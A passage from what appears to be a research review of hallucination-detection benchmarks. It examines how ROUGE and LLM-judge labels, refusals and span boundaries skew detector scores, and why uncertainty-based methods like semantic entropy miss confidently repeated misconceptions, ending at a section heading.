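For the judge, a − b is 67/91 − 3/109, or 0.71. For ROUGE it is 67/167 − 3/33, or 0.31. If the labelling mistakes were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.71 with the judge's labels and 0.59 with ROUGE's. ROUGE's labels should therefore have given detectors lower scores than the judge's did. For Mistral the scores were mostly higher, so ROUGE's mistakes must correlate with something the detectors measure.

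Answer length is the likely explanation. EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and length alone is the best detector in both ROUGE columns above. In another test, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC based on ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

Answer length still predicts wrong answers to some extent when the labels come from the judge, which labels answers better than ROUGE does. When the prompt included five short example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral with the judge's labels. That is better than EigenScore (0.694) and slightly worse than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, length scored 0.721, below both methods. The examples also shrank many of the gaps between ROUGE and the judge, presumably because they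 made the answers look more like the references.

The headline AUROC of 0.852 could also come from a reversed score. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, although several are within 0.01 of it, so the software may reverse any score that ranks answers backwards, as OpenHalDet's appears to do. Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.42), while ROUGE labels long answers as wrong. The AUROC before reversal could therefore have been 0.148, in which case perplexity used in the normal way would have failed badly on those labels. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

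### When the judge shares the misconception

A language model used as a judge may have learned the same falsehood as the tested model, because both trained on similar text, and it could then mark the error as correct. ROUGE doesn't have this problem because it only measures word overlap with a reference answer.

A judge that labels misconceptions correct would inflate the AUROC of detectors that miss them. In the toy example from the first section, the detector gave the false Gates answer a score of only 0.2 and had an AUROC of 0.78. If the judge labels that answer correct, the answers still labeled false have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and those labeled correct have 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC rises to 1 because the detector's one serious failure now counts as a success.

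There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a stronger judge from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

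Kim, Garg and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. However, the questions tested general knowledge, not misconceptions, and the judge had no reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) argues that a GPT judge could overlook errors in clinical text from another GPT model for the same reason, but does not measure this.

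Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't guarantee that it will grade by that reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones and asking 13 judges to grade answers against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false reference was plausible, and from 98.5% to 49.8% when it was a random answer of the same kind. GPT-5 lost only one to two points. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

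The most relevant trials are those where the answer contradicts the reference but matches what the judge has learned, because the same conflict arises when an answer repeats a misconception the judge has also learned. On science questions where the reference was replaced with a plausible false answer, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 6% of such answers, GPT-5 4% and Qwen-2.5-72B 59%. Some of Qwen's errors reflect general leniency, because it also accepted 31% of plausible false answers when the reference was right. GPT-4o more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting 40% of the answers that matched the false reference. A judge that made this mistake because it had learned a misconception would mark true answers as wrong.

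In those trials the judge's belief was true and the reference was false, the reverse of what happens with a misconception. Lee and colleagues came closer to that case by using questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. The judges graded about equally well with the original reference and with their own answer in its place. If they had relied on their own wrong answers instead of the reference, they should have done worse with the original.

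That result is somewhat reassuring, but many of those wrong answers were probably guesses, and a reference may override a guess more easily than a learned falsehood. Lee and colleagues also found that judges ignored the reference more often for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, and a widespread misconception is probably more like a stable fact.

None of these studies tested real misconceptions, so they don't show how often a judge marks one as correct. It would take little work to test this directly by giving judges TruthfulQA's false reference answers, with and without the answer key, and counting how many they accept. New questions would be better, because the judges may have trained on TruthfulQA's. Giving judges a list of known wrong answers, as OpenHalDet does, should make them less likely to accept a misconception.

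Using several judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, who together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If most of the judges have learned the same misconception, a majority vote will accept it as correct.

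### Is "I don't know" a wrong answer?

TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, OpenHalDet excludes it, and *The Illusion of Progress* counts it as a hallucination. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but the results differ widely.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt contained five examples. The judge marked 29.2% of all its responses correct, or about 1,054, which leaves about 1,864 false answers. The error rate is 71% if refusals count as wrong, 64% if they are excluded, and 52% if they count as correct. The paper counts them as wrong, so refusals, which assert nothing false, make up more than a quarter of Llama's "hallucinations" on this dataset.

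The effect on AUROC can be larger. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.65 on the false and correct answers alone. It might give refusals its highest scores, because they signal uncertainty, or its lowest, because they are fluent and predictable phrases. With Llama's counts, the results would be:

| Scores for refusals | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
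| Higher than for any other answer | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Lower than for any other answer | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are extreme cases, but they show that the same detector can look good, mediocre or worse than chance without any change in how it ranks false answers against correct ones.

Excluding refusals is the cleanest choice for a study of false answers, but it can affect which errors are left to score. If models give up guesses more readily than misconceptions, as conjectured earlier, a prompt that invites "I don't know" leaves a larger share of misconceptions among the errors, which may change the detector's score.

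### Cases on which people disagree

Human annotation avoids a judge's blind spots, at least when the annotators check their sources, but it doesn't settle every case. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label 750 summaries by ten models. The labels show whether a summary is faithful to its source passage, not whether it is true.

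Bao and colleagues call a hallucination "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it, for example because it corrects a mistake in the passage. An "unwanted" hallucination is clear and unacceptable, and a "questionable" one is one that reasonable people could disagree about. A summary without any of these is "consistent".

Annotators' agreement on consistent and unwanted summaries was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. It fell to 0.582 when questionable summaries formed a third class and benign ones counted as consistent. Both figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

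Some models' scores change greatly depending on which cases count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 48% of its summaries if only unwanted cases count, 61% if questionable cases are added, and 83% if benign ones are also included. Its rank among the ten models dropped from joint third to seventh as the definition widened. The 83% figure includes summaries that were counted as hallucinated because they added true or reasonable statements.

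For the detector test, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable cases as hallucinations. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on the hallucinated summaries and on the others, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o with a simple judging prompt scored 56.2%.

These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues selected passages for which five popular detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so this selection lowers the average score of those five. GPT-4o as a judge was one of the five and RAGAS was not, so comparing the two is unfair. The 62% is a score on difficult cases, and the same detector could do much better on an ordinary sample.

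### Which words are wrong?

In some benchmarks, detectors mark the false words instead of scoring the whole answer, so annotators also have to decide where each error starts and ends. Suppose a model writes "The novel appeared in 1815", the correct year is 1813, and a detector marks "1815". One annotator might mark the same four characters and another might mark "appeared in 1815", which has 16. Against the second annotation, the detector scores 0 if the boundaries have to match exactly. It scores 0.25 if the metric divides the number of characters both marked by the number either marked, 0.40 on character-level F1, and 1 if the metric only checks whether the detector flagged the right sentence.

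In an example of their own, Belikova and Rykov compare one prediction with annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and its score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00. All four comparisons count as "span-level" evaluation, so two papers could report very different span-level scores for equally good detectors.

They also measured how much real annotators differ, using 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings. In 22% of the pairs where two annotators marked different text, one annotator's markings lay within the other's and had the same number of separate pieces. These annotators had apparently found the same error and disagreed only about how much text it covered.

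Belikova and Rykov then scored each annotator against the others, as if that annotator were a detector. They used as the reference either the text that a majority of the others had marked or all the text that any of them had marked.

| Metric | Against the majority | Against everything marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries (F1) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Characters (F1) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

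A detector that marked errors just as people do would therefore score 0.29 or less on exact boundaries, so a low score on that metric is weak evidence that a detector missed the error.

Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to a marking that lies inside the annotated text, however short, and none to one that extends beyond it. They show that this makes the metric easy to exploit. Marking a single character inside every annotated passage scores a perfect 1.00 while covering only 3% of the annotated characters. They recommend reporting the metric together with a measure of character overlap, on which the same strategy scores 0.03.

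## Why do detectors based on uncertainty miss misconceptions?

Even with perfect labels, a detector can find only errors that affect the signal it measures. Perplexity, agreement between samples and stated confidence all measure how certain a model is of an answer, on the assumption that it is less certain when it is wrong. This assumption often holds for guesses but often fails for misconceptions, because a model learns a popular falsehood the same way it learns a fact, from many repetitions in its training text.

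### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the easiest of these measures to work out by hand. It takes four steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. An entailment classifier compares them in pairs, and two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse, which probably explains why Farquhar and colleagues' software separated those two correct answers.
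3. It calculates each group's share of the samples. If token probabilities are available, it can weight the groups by those instead.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread over more groups.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula for the last step, where p is a group's share and the sum runs over all groups:

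semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Ten identical answers give 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30 nats. The next table applies the formula to invented counts for three questions.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the protein stard10 do? | Six different invented functions | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 |
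| Who is the richest person who didn't finish high school? | "Bill Gates" nine times, "Mark Zuckerberg" once | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra" nine times, "Sydney" once | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

For stard10, the group of three contributes 0.361, the two groups of two together contribute 0.644, and the three single answers contribute 0.691, for a total of 1.696. For each of the other two questions, the large group contributes 0.095 and the single answer 0.230.

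A threshold of 1 nat flags the invented answer and passes the other two. No threshold can flag "Bill Gates" and pass "Canberra", because their scores are identical. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it would give the same result if Zuckerberg were the right answer, or if Sydney were the capital. It also gives one score per question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.33.

### Why the falsehood is stable

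When a model hasn't learned what the protein stard10 does, it divides its probability among many plausible functions. It still gives an answer, a tendency that *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links to training that rewards fluent answers over admissions of ignorance. Repeated sampling then produces several incompatible answers.

For the question about high school, the training text favours one wrong answer. A model that fits its training text well should therefore give that answer a high probability, which a detector based on perplexity treats as a sign of a good answer. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between samples, and it would find few if nine out of ten samples gave the answer "Bill Gates".

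Stated confidence has the same weakness, and the evidence is not limited to misconceptions. Kim and colleagues asked models from several families for a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100% on about 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,300 SimpleQA questions. The models consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Their confidence was rarely near zero unless they declined to answer, so the score added little information beyond the reply itself.

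### The results of 2024 and their limits

Farquhar and colleagues presented their version of semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not misconceptions or other consistent errors. They described it as progress on "a portion" of the problem of overseeing language models.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a paper on the medical use of language models, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence, both in question answering and in longer texts. Accuracy rose when models answered only the questions with low entropy. However, the tests used models of the LLaMA 2 generation, and the averages combine guesses and misconceptions in unknown proportions.

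The clinical paper recommends the method as a safety gate because an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is true on average, but there are many popular falsehoods about health, which is one of TruthfulQA's categories. If a model has learned one, its samples would agree and the falsehood would pass the gate. A clinician who was reassured by the low uncertainty score would be worse off than with no score.

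### When correct answers look less certain than false ones

If a model's misconceptions were exactly as stable across samples as its correct answers, semantic entropy could not tell them apart, and its AUROC would be 0.5. If the misconceptions were more stable, they would tend to get lower entropy than the correct answers, and the AUROC would fall below 0.5.

Suppose a model has learned the falsehood about Gates but not the superstition that broken mirrors bring bad luck. If it is asked ten times what happens when you smash a mirror, its answers might be that nothing special happens (four times), that you will have glass to clean up (three), that you might cut yourself (two), and that the mirror breaks (one). All ten answers are true, but their meanings differ, so the entropy is 1.28 nats. The false answer "Bill Gates" still scores 0.33, so the detector flags the true answers instead.

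Correct answers can look uncertain. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions within the models' knowledge. This could be common with myths, since a myth usually has one familiar form and there are many ways to say it is untrue, but that is a conjecture.

PARALLAX reports the most striking reversal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector draws ten completions for each prompt and measures how much each activation varies across them. A logistic probe, trained on labelled answers, turns these variances into a score. On Llama-3.3-70B, the detector's AUROC was 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Even if the TruthfulQA test set had only about 327 answers (20% of the total), random guessing would rarely give an AUROC outside 0.44 to 0.56.

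Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the failure on TruthfulQA to "confident myths", false answers that the model produces with little variation. They note that reversing the score would give 0.73 on TruthfulQA. The same reversal would turn 0.82 on HaluBench into 0.18, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of error to expect.

The explanation is plausible, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. A probe trained on labelled answers learns whether low variance indicates a true or a false answer. If myths had low variance, training on TruthfulQA should have taught the probe to classify low-variance answers as false, and the AUROC should have been above 0.5. Llama was also given the false answers rather than generating them, so they may not reflect misconceptions it had learned. And if the appendix is right that all text came from greedy decoding, the ten completions were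 identical and had no variance to measure.

The way the data were split could also have caused the reversal. TruthfulQA supplied one true and one false answer to each of 817 questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe balancing the labels in the split but don't mention keeping each pair together. If they didn't, most test answers would have a partner in the training set with the same question and the opposite label. If the ten completions depended only on the question, both partners would have the same variances, and whatever the probe learned from one would be wrong for the other. This would push the AUROC below 0.5 whether or not the false answers were myths. This explanation is only a possibility, because HaluEval and MedHallu would probably show the same effect if they were also sampled in pairs, but their AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.57. Rerunning the test with the pairs kept together would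 show whether the split caused the reversal.

The other uncertainty-based detectors in PARALLAX show no reversal on TruthfulQA. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.56 and average token probability scored 0.51. Neither exceeded 0.56 on any of the six datasets, so these results can't show that misconceptions are especially hard to detect, although one would expect near-chance scores if misconceptions and truths look alike.

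OpenHalDet tested perplexity on TruthfulQA with answers that models generated during the test. However, its software appears to flip any score that rates false answers as more reliable than true ones, so its results would not show such a reversal. The arithmetic gives reason to expect a reversal, but nobody has yet demonstrated it cleanly on a model's own misconceptions.

### Miss rates by type of error

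Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed results by error type. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods received only the original question, and the labels came from the re-elicitation test described earlier.

Seven of the 14 methods rely on uncertainty, which they estimate from the wording of replies, disagreement between samples or internal activations. The table gives their average results. In "persistent errors", which Kim and colleagues call confabulations, the model commits to a wrong answer under every wording of the question. Semantic illusions are wrong answers that at least one rewording corrects. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a miss is a wrong answer that the method fails to flag.

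| | Persistent errors | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, labels without the "I don't know" instruction | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean score, labels with it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, labels without it | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, labels with it | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Without the instruction, the detectors handled persistent errors slightly better than semantic illusions. With it, they missed half of the persistent errors. (Across all 14 methods, persistent errors were already a little harder to detect without the instruction.)

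The instruction that let a model admit ignorance changed only the labels, so the rise from 34.2% to 50.4% does not mean that errors became harder to detect. For persistent errors and expressed uncertainty combined, weighted by their shares, the miss rate was about 34% under one set of labels and about 33% under the other. The instruction separated the errors that a model repeats regardless from those it drops when allowed to admit ignorance, and the detectors had already been missing more of the repeated errors.

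This fits the earlier conjecture that misconceptions make up more of the errors that persist, but doesn't prove it, because a model that assigns every obscure French painter to Paris could make equally persistent errors.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The standard deviation across the seven methods was 33.5 percentage points, so some missed far more than half of the persistent errors and others far fewer. Treating the seven as a sample of all such methods gives a 95% interval around 50.4% of about 19% to 81%. The difference for each method would be more informative, since the same seven methods produced both columns, but Kim and colleagues report averages. The 50.4% is also based on only 4% of the wrong answers. The miss rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate for correct answers, which the results don't include, because a detector could miss no errors simply by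 flagging every answer.

Averages by type of signal show the same pattern. Detectors that infer uncertainty from the wording of replies were the worst at finding persistent errors, since a reply without hedging has no sign of uncertainty in its wording. Detectors that use internal activations were the best of the uncertainty-based groups. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group.

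The methods that attempt corrections fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent errors they flagged. A system that responds to high uncertainty by asking the model to try again is therefore likely to help mainly with errors that a new wording would have fixed anyway.

### Is a high score for expressed uncertainty a failure?

Under both sets of labels, the seven detectors gave their highest scores to replies that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because a reply that admits ignorance isn't a hallucination by their definition. They warn that a detector can seem effective just by finding such replies.

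The warning is sound for benchmarks that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, as *The Illusion of Progress* does, but it applies less well to their own data. By the definitions, nearly all of the questions that gained this label when the instruction was added must have been persistent errors before. The model had therefore committed to a false answer under the original prompt, and a detector that flags such an answer has caught a real error.

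The high scores show that uncertainty-based detectors are best at finding errors that the model would have replaced with "I don't know" if the prompt had allowed that answer. An operator could avoid those errors by adding that permission to the prompt. The detector is most needed for the remaining errors, which it is worst at finding.

### Confident errors from models that know the answer

A model can also be confidently wrong when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In HACK, Simhi and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that 9% to 43% of the errors made despite this knowledge had high certainty. A detector that used the same certainty measure and threshold would miss all of these high-certainty errors. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, so most operators would probably not choose a better one.

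The 9% to 43% is a share of errors despite knowledge, and these are a small part of all errors. The base version of Mistral knew the answer to 31% of the Natural Questions, and realistic prompts made it answer about 9% of those incorrectly. By first-token probability, about 40% of such errors were certain. Multiplying the three gives roughly 1% of all questions, against 64% for which the model never produced the correct answer. (The figure is approximate because the last two percentages come from different sets of prompts.)

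Simhi and colleagues first reported this result in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and named these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They used only two changed prompts, one in the voice of a child with a school project and the other the story about two students sitting a test. Between 10% and 40% of the errors exceeded the certainty threshold. HACK found a similar range with 56 prompts that were more natural, so the effect doesn't depend on the original two.

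Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for the base model would therefore miss many more errors in the tuned one. Greater size didn't help either, at least for Gemma, whose 27-billion-parameter model was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

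Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that make a model abstain when its samples disagree or its entropy is high. These methods did well on errors overall but much worse on confident errors. This is partly due to how confident errors were defined. An error had to score high on one measure of certainty to count as confident, so it would tend to score high on related measures too.

Neither study gives a rate for misconceptions, because both exclude errors where the model lacks the correct answer. They do show that a model's high certainty is weak evidence that its answer is true, even when it has the correct answer to draw on.

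### Would more samples or better calibration help?

These detectors could be given more samples or better-calibrated scores, but whether more sampling helps depends on the kind of error. The verdicts below follow from how the methods work, and no study has tested them side by side.

| Kind of false answer | More samples of the same question | Samples of reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that varies from sample to sample | Helps | Helps |
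| Guess with a strong default, such as "Paris" | Helps little | Helps if the default depends on the wording |
| Error despite knowledge | Helps if the correct answer sometimes appears | Often helps |
| Misconception | Does not help | Helps only if the model has also learned the correct fact |

Suppose a model is guessing and gives its most common answer 60% of the time. With five samples, as in OpenHalDet, all five are that answer 8% of the time, which makes the guess look perfectly certain. This happens 0.6% of the time with ten samples, and almost never with the 20 that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use.

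As the number of samples grows, the entropy approaches 0.33 nats for an answer that the model gives 90% of the time, whether that answer is correct or a misconception. If the model repeats the misconception 98% of the time, the entropy approaches 0.10 nats, which is lower than for a correct answer given 90% of the time. Extra samples then make the detector more consistently wrong, because they remove the noise that sometimes gave the misconception the higher entropy.

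Rewording the question can expose errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, because it answers correctly under some wordings, but the effect may be small. In Kim and colleagues' data, Llama answered 13% of the paraphrases correctly for the median semantic illusion. If all its other answers agreed, the entropy would be 0.39 nats, hardly more than the 0.33 for "Canberra". Rewording works better when the wrong answers also vary, or when the model is correct about half the time, which raises the entropy to at least 0.69.

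A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 90% are correct 90% of the time. Calibration usually converts each raw score into a new one without changing the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every misconception. If 90 of 100 answers with an entropy of 0.33 are correct and the other 10 are misconceptions, a confidence of 90% for each answer is calibrated but doesn't distinguish the false answers from the correct ones. On a set of questions about popular myths, half the answers with that entropy might be false, and a confidence of 90% would be far too high. Recalibrating on myths would lower the confidence of every answer in the set, including the correct ones.

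Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's method controls the false-alarm rate by comparing each new question with a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. For any measure of uncertainty, it computes a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions. If only two of them have an entropy of 1.70 or more, the stard10 question gets a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03. If 40 of them have an entropy of 0.33 or more, the Gates question gets a p-value of 0.41. With a single measure and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the method flags p-values below a cut-off slightly under 0.10, so it flags the invention in the stard10 answer but misses the misconception in the Gates answer.

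Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine several measures to make detection more robust, but all of them depend on how far the model's samples agree, so a misconception that the model repeats consistently looks normal on each. With a large enough calibration set, the method keeps the false-alarm rate below the chosen limit with high probability, but it offers no such guarantee for missed errors.

Their labels also favour this kind of detector. A question counts as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of the 20 samples match the reference answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 or more, so a model that answers correctly 15 times out of 20 is labelled as hallucinating. Because the labels partly reflect instability, measures of instability look better than they would if the task were only to pick out false answers.

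Changing the model could do more than adjusting its scores. If its training text contained both the claim about Gates and the correction, further training might make its answers alternate between the two, which would raise the entropy. A model that has learned only the claim has no alternative answer to give, so evidence against the claim has to come from something other than the model's uncertainty.

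## Can detectors that read text, evidence or internal activations find misconceptions?

Other detectors don't depend on how certain the model is. Some use only the text of the question and answer, some use the model's activations, and some look for outside evidence. Much of the testing on misconceptions uses TruthfulQA. Its true and false answers also differ in style, which makes the results hard to interpret.

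### Text alone: Sydney and Canberra

A sentence encoder turns texts into points on a sphere. Training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, moves the points for each pair close together and the points for unrelated texts far apart. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ by one word, and the two names appear in similar contexts. The training doesn't reward the encoder for separating the sentences by truth, so their points end up close to each other and about equally close to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

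Marín therefore predicts that embeddings can't distinguish a false answer from a true one of the same form, though he notes that this hasn't yet been formally proved. Entailment classifiers have a different problem. They should detect that "Sydney" contradicts a page stating that Canberra is Australia's capital, but TruthfulQA supplies no such page. The classifier presumably has only the question as its premise, and the question entails neither answer.

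Marín tested these methods on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Cosine similarity treats an answer as safer the closer it lies to the question. His own directional measure uses the direction of the step from the question to the answer:

d = (answer − question) / length of (answer − question)

score = d · m

Here m is the average direction for a set of correct answers, scaled to length 1. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a low score suggests that the answer may be wrong. He also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the labeled embeddings.

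| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.311 | 0.286–0.336 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.365 | 0.340–0.392 |
| Directional measure, tested answers left out of the average | 0.535 | 0.473–0.600 |
| Directional measure, tested answers included in the average | 0.579 | 0.551–0.607 |
| Trained classifier | 0.731 | 0.706–0.756 |

Cosine similarity and the entailment classifier both clearly tend to score false answers as more trustworthy than true ones. By cosine similarity, a randomly chosen false answer is closer to its question than a true one 63.5% of the time, so an operator who relied on closeness would tend to trust the misconceptions.

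Marín takes all of this as support for his prediction. But if true and false answers were indistinguishable, the untrained methods should score about 0.5, not 0.311, so TruthfulQA's answers must differ in some systematic way. He describes the two answers in each pair as sharing vocabulary and sentence structure. That fits Sydney and Canberra, but "seven years of bad luck" and "nothing special happens" have no words in common.

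The directional measure fits the prediction better. Marín attributes the gap between 0.579 and 0.535 to leakage, because the higher figure uses an average that includes the tested answers. Chance alone may explain the gap, since each true answer makes up only 1/817 of that average and the interval around 0.535 includes 0.579. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, reported 0.478 for 800 pairs. The measure contains at most a weak signal about misconceptions.

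That earlier version also reported an AUROC of 0.96 for the directional measure on 142 fabrications, such as a "Federal Department of Inflation Control". The apparent contrast between fabrications and misconceptions may have arisen because the measure detected who wrote each answer, since a person wrote the false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct ones.

### Is the difference in TruthfulQA one of style?

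Marín attributes the trained classifier's score of 0.731 to writing style. He says the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones, but he reports no test of this on TruthfulQA.

The 2026 paper *judging by the cover* provides one, although it had a different purpose. It trained a logistic regression on six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. The classifier never saw the question. It reached an AUROC of 0.715 on the 790 pairs in TruthfulQA's two-choice version, with both answers to each question kept together in either the training or the test data. That is close to Marín's 0.731, so his classifier may have needed little beyond style.

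Retraining the classifier without some of the features shows which ones matter:

| Features removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Number of words | 0.709 |
| Rate of hedging words | 0.707 |
| Average word length | 0.690 |
| Number of negation words | 0.641 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |

Marín is probably right that style explains much of the score, but wrong about which aspect of style matters most. Negation contributes far more than length or hedging. (Removing one feature at a time can understate its role if another feature carries the same information, so length and hedging may matter somewhat more than the table suggests.)

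Negation could also explain why the entailment classifier's scores were reversed. Such classifiers often learn to associate negation with contradiction, so if true answers contain more denials, the classifier would rate them as contradicted more often. Marín instead suggests that the classifier scores misconceptions higher because of their confident tone. Scoring only the pairs in which neither answer contains a negation would help distinguish the two explanations.

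It is debatable whether negation counts as style. *judging by the cover* points out that TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so a denial is often the right answer. A detector that learns to rate denials as true has learned a real pattern in this dataset, but it would also rate the false claim "Vaccines do not prevent measles" as true.

The paper offers a cleaned version of the benchmark. Its software repeatedly removes the pair that most reinforces the six-feature pattern and retrains the classifier, until the AUROC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any pairs that don't push the score back over the limit. This leaves 476 pairs, on which the six features score 0.528. Running Marín's methods on these pairs would show how much the six features raise or lower their scores. But the cleaning probably removes many of the myths that call for a plain "no", so the remaining misconceptions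 may not be typical.

### How a probe learns from activations

A probe has access to more than the text, because the activations also reflect what the model has learned about the subject. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu train their version of SAPLMA as follows:

1. Software runs the model on a question and a labelled answer, and saves the activations at the answer's last token from one layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gives 8,192 numbers.
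2. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is false.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that false answers get high probabilities and correct ones get low probabilities.
4. The procedure compares several layers by cross-validation and keeps the best. For this model it chose layer 56 of 80.

OpenHalDet's SAPLMA uses a small neural network on the last layer instead, so results under the same name may come from different detectors.

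The probe can learn any difference between the two sets of labelled answers, including a difference in their use of negation. It has 8,192 weights and only about 1,300 training answers from TruthfulQA, so it could fit the training data perfectly. Only its scores on other answers are therefore informative.

On Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.751 on TruthfulQA (95% interval 0.727 to 0.773). Across twelve models, its mean AUROC was 0.706, and its scores ranged from 0.634 on Gemma-3-4b to 0.874 on Qwen2.5-72B. The text-only control in PARALLAX scored 0.69, but its formula doesn't show how it scored single answers. The six-feature classifier, which scored 0.715, is a better comparison, even though it used slightly fewer pairs. SAPLMA scored lower than this classifier on nine of the twelve models.

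Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless say that their leading probes all have a verified gap over the control, which they take as proof of a real internal signal. For their own probe, DRIFT, the gap is 0.04, inside the 0.05 margin they use to flag suspicious results.

Comparing the models with each other gives better evidence of a real signal, because all twelve processed the same supplied answers and so had identical cues in the text. SAPLMA averaged 0.785 on the three models with at least 70 billion parameters and 0.680 on the other nine. Larger models know more facts, which would explain the difference, but they may also have memorised more of TruthfulQA, which has been public since 2021. The trend also has exceptions, such as Phi-4-mini, the smallest model at 3.8 billion parameters, which scored 0.703 while the much larger Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.677.

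PARALLAX also includes P(True), a form of self-evaluation. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.68 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. The TruthfulQA score is lower than SAPLMA's 0.751 but is arguably better evidence that the model recognises some misconceptions, because P(True) doesn't train on the benchmark's labels and so can't learn from them that denials tend to be correct. Llama might still have memorised the answers, or it might tend to accept denials in general.

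### When the model has learned the falsehood

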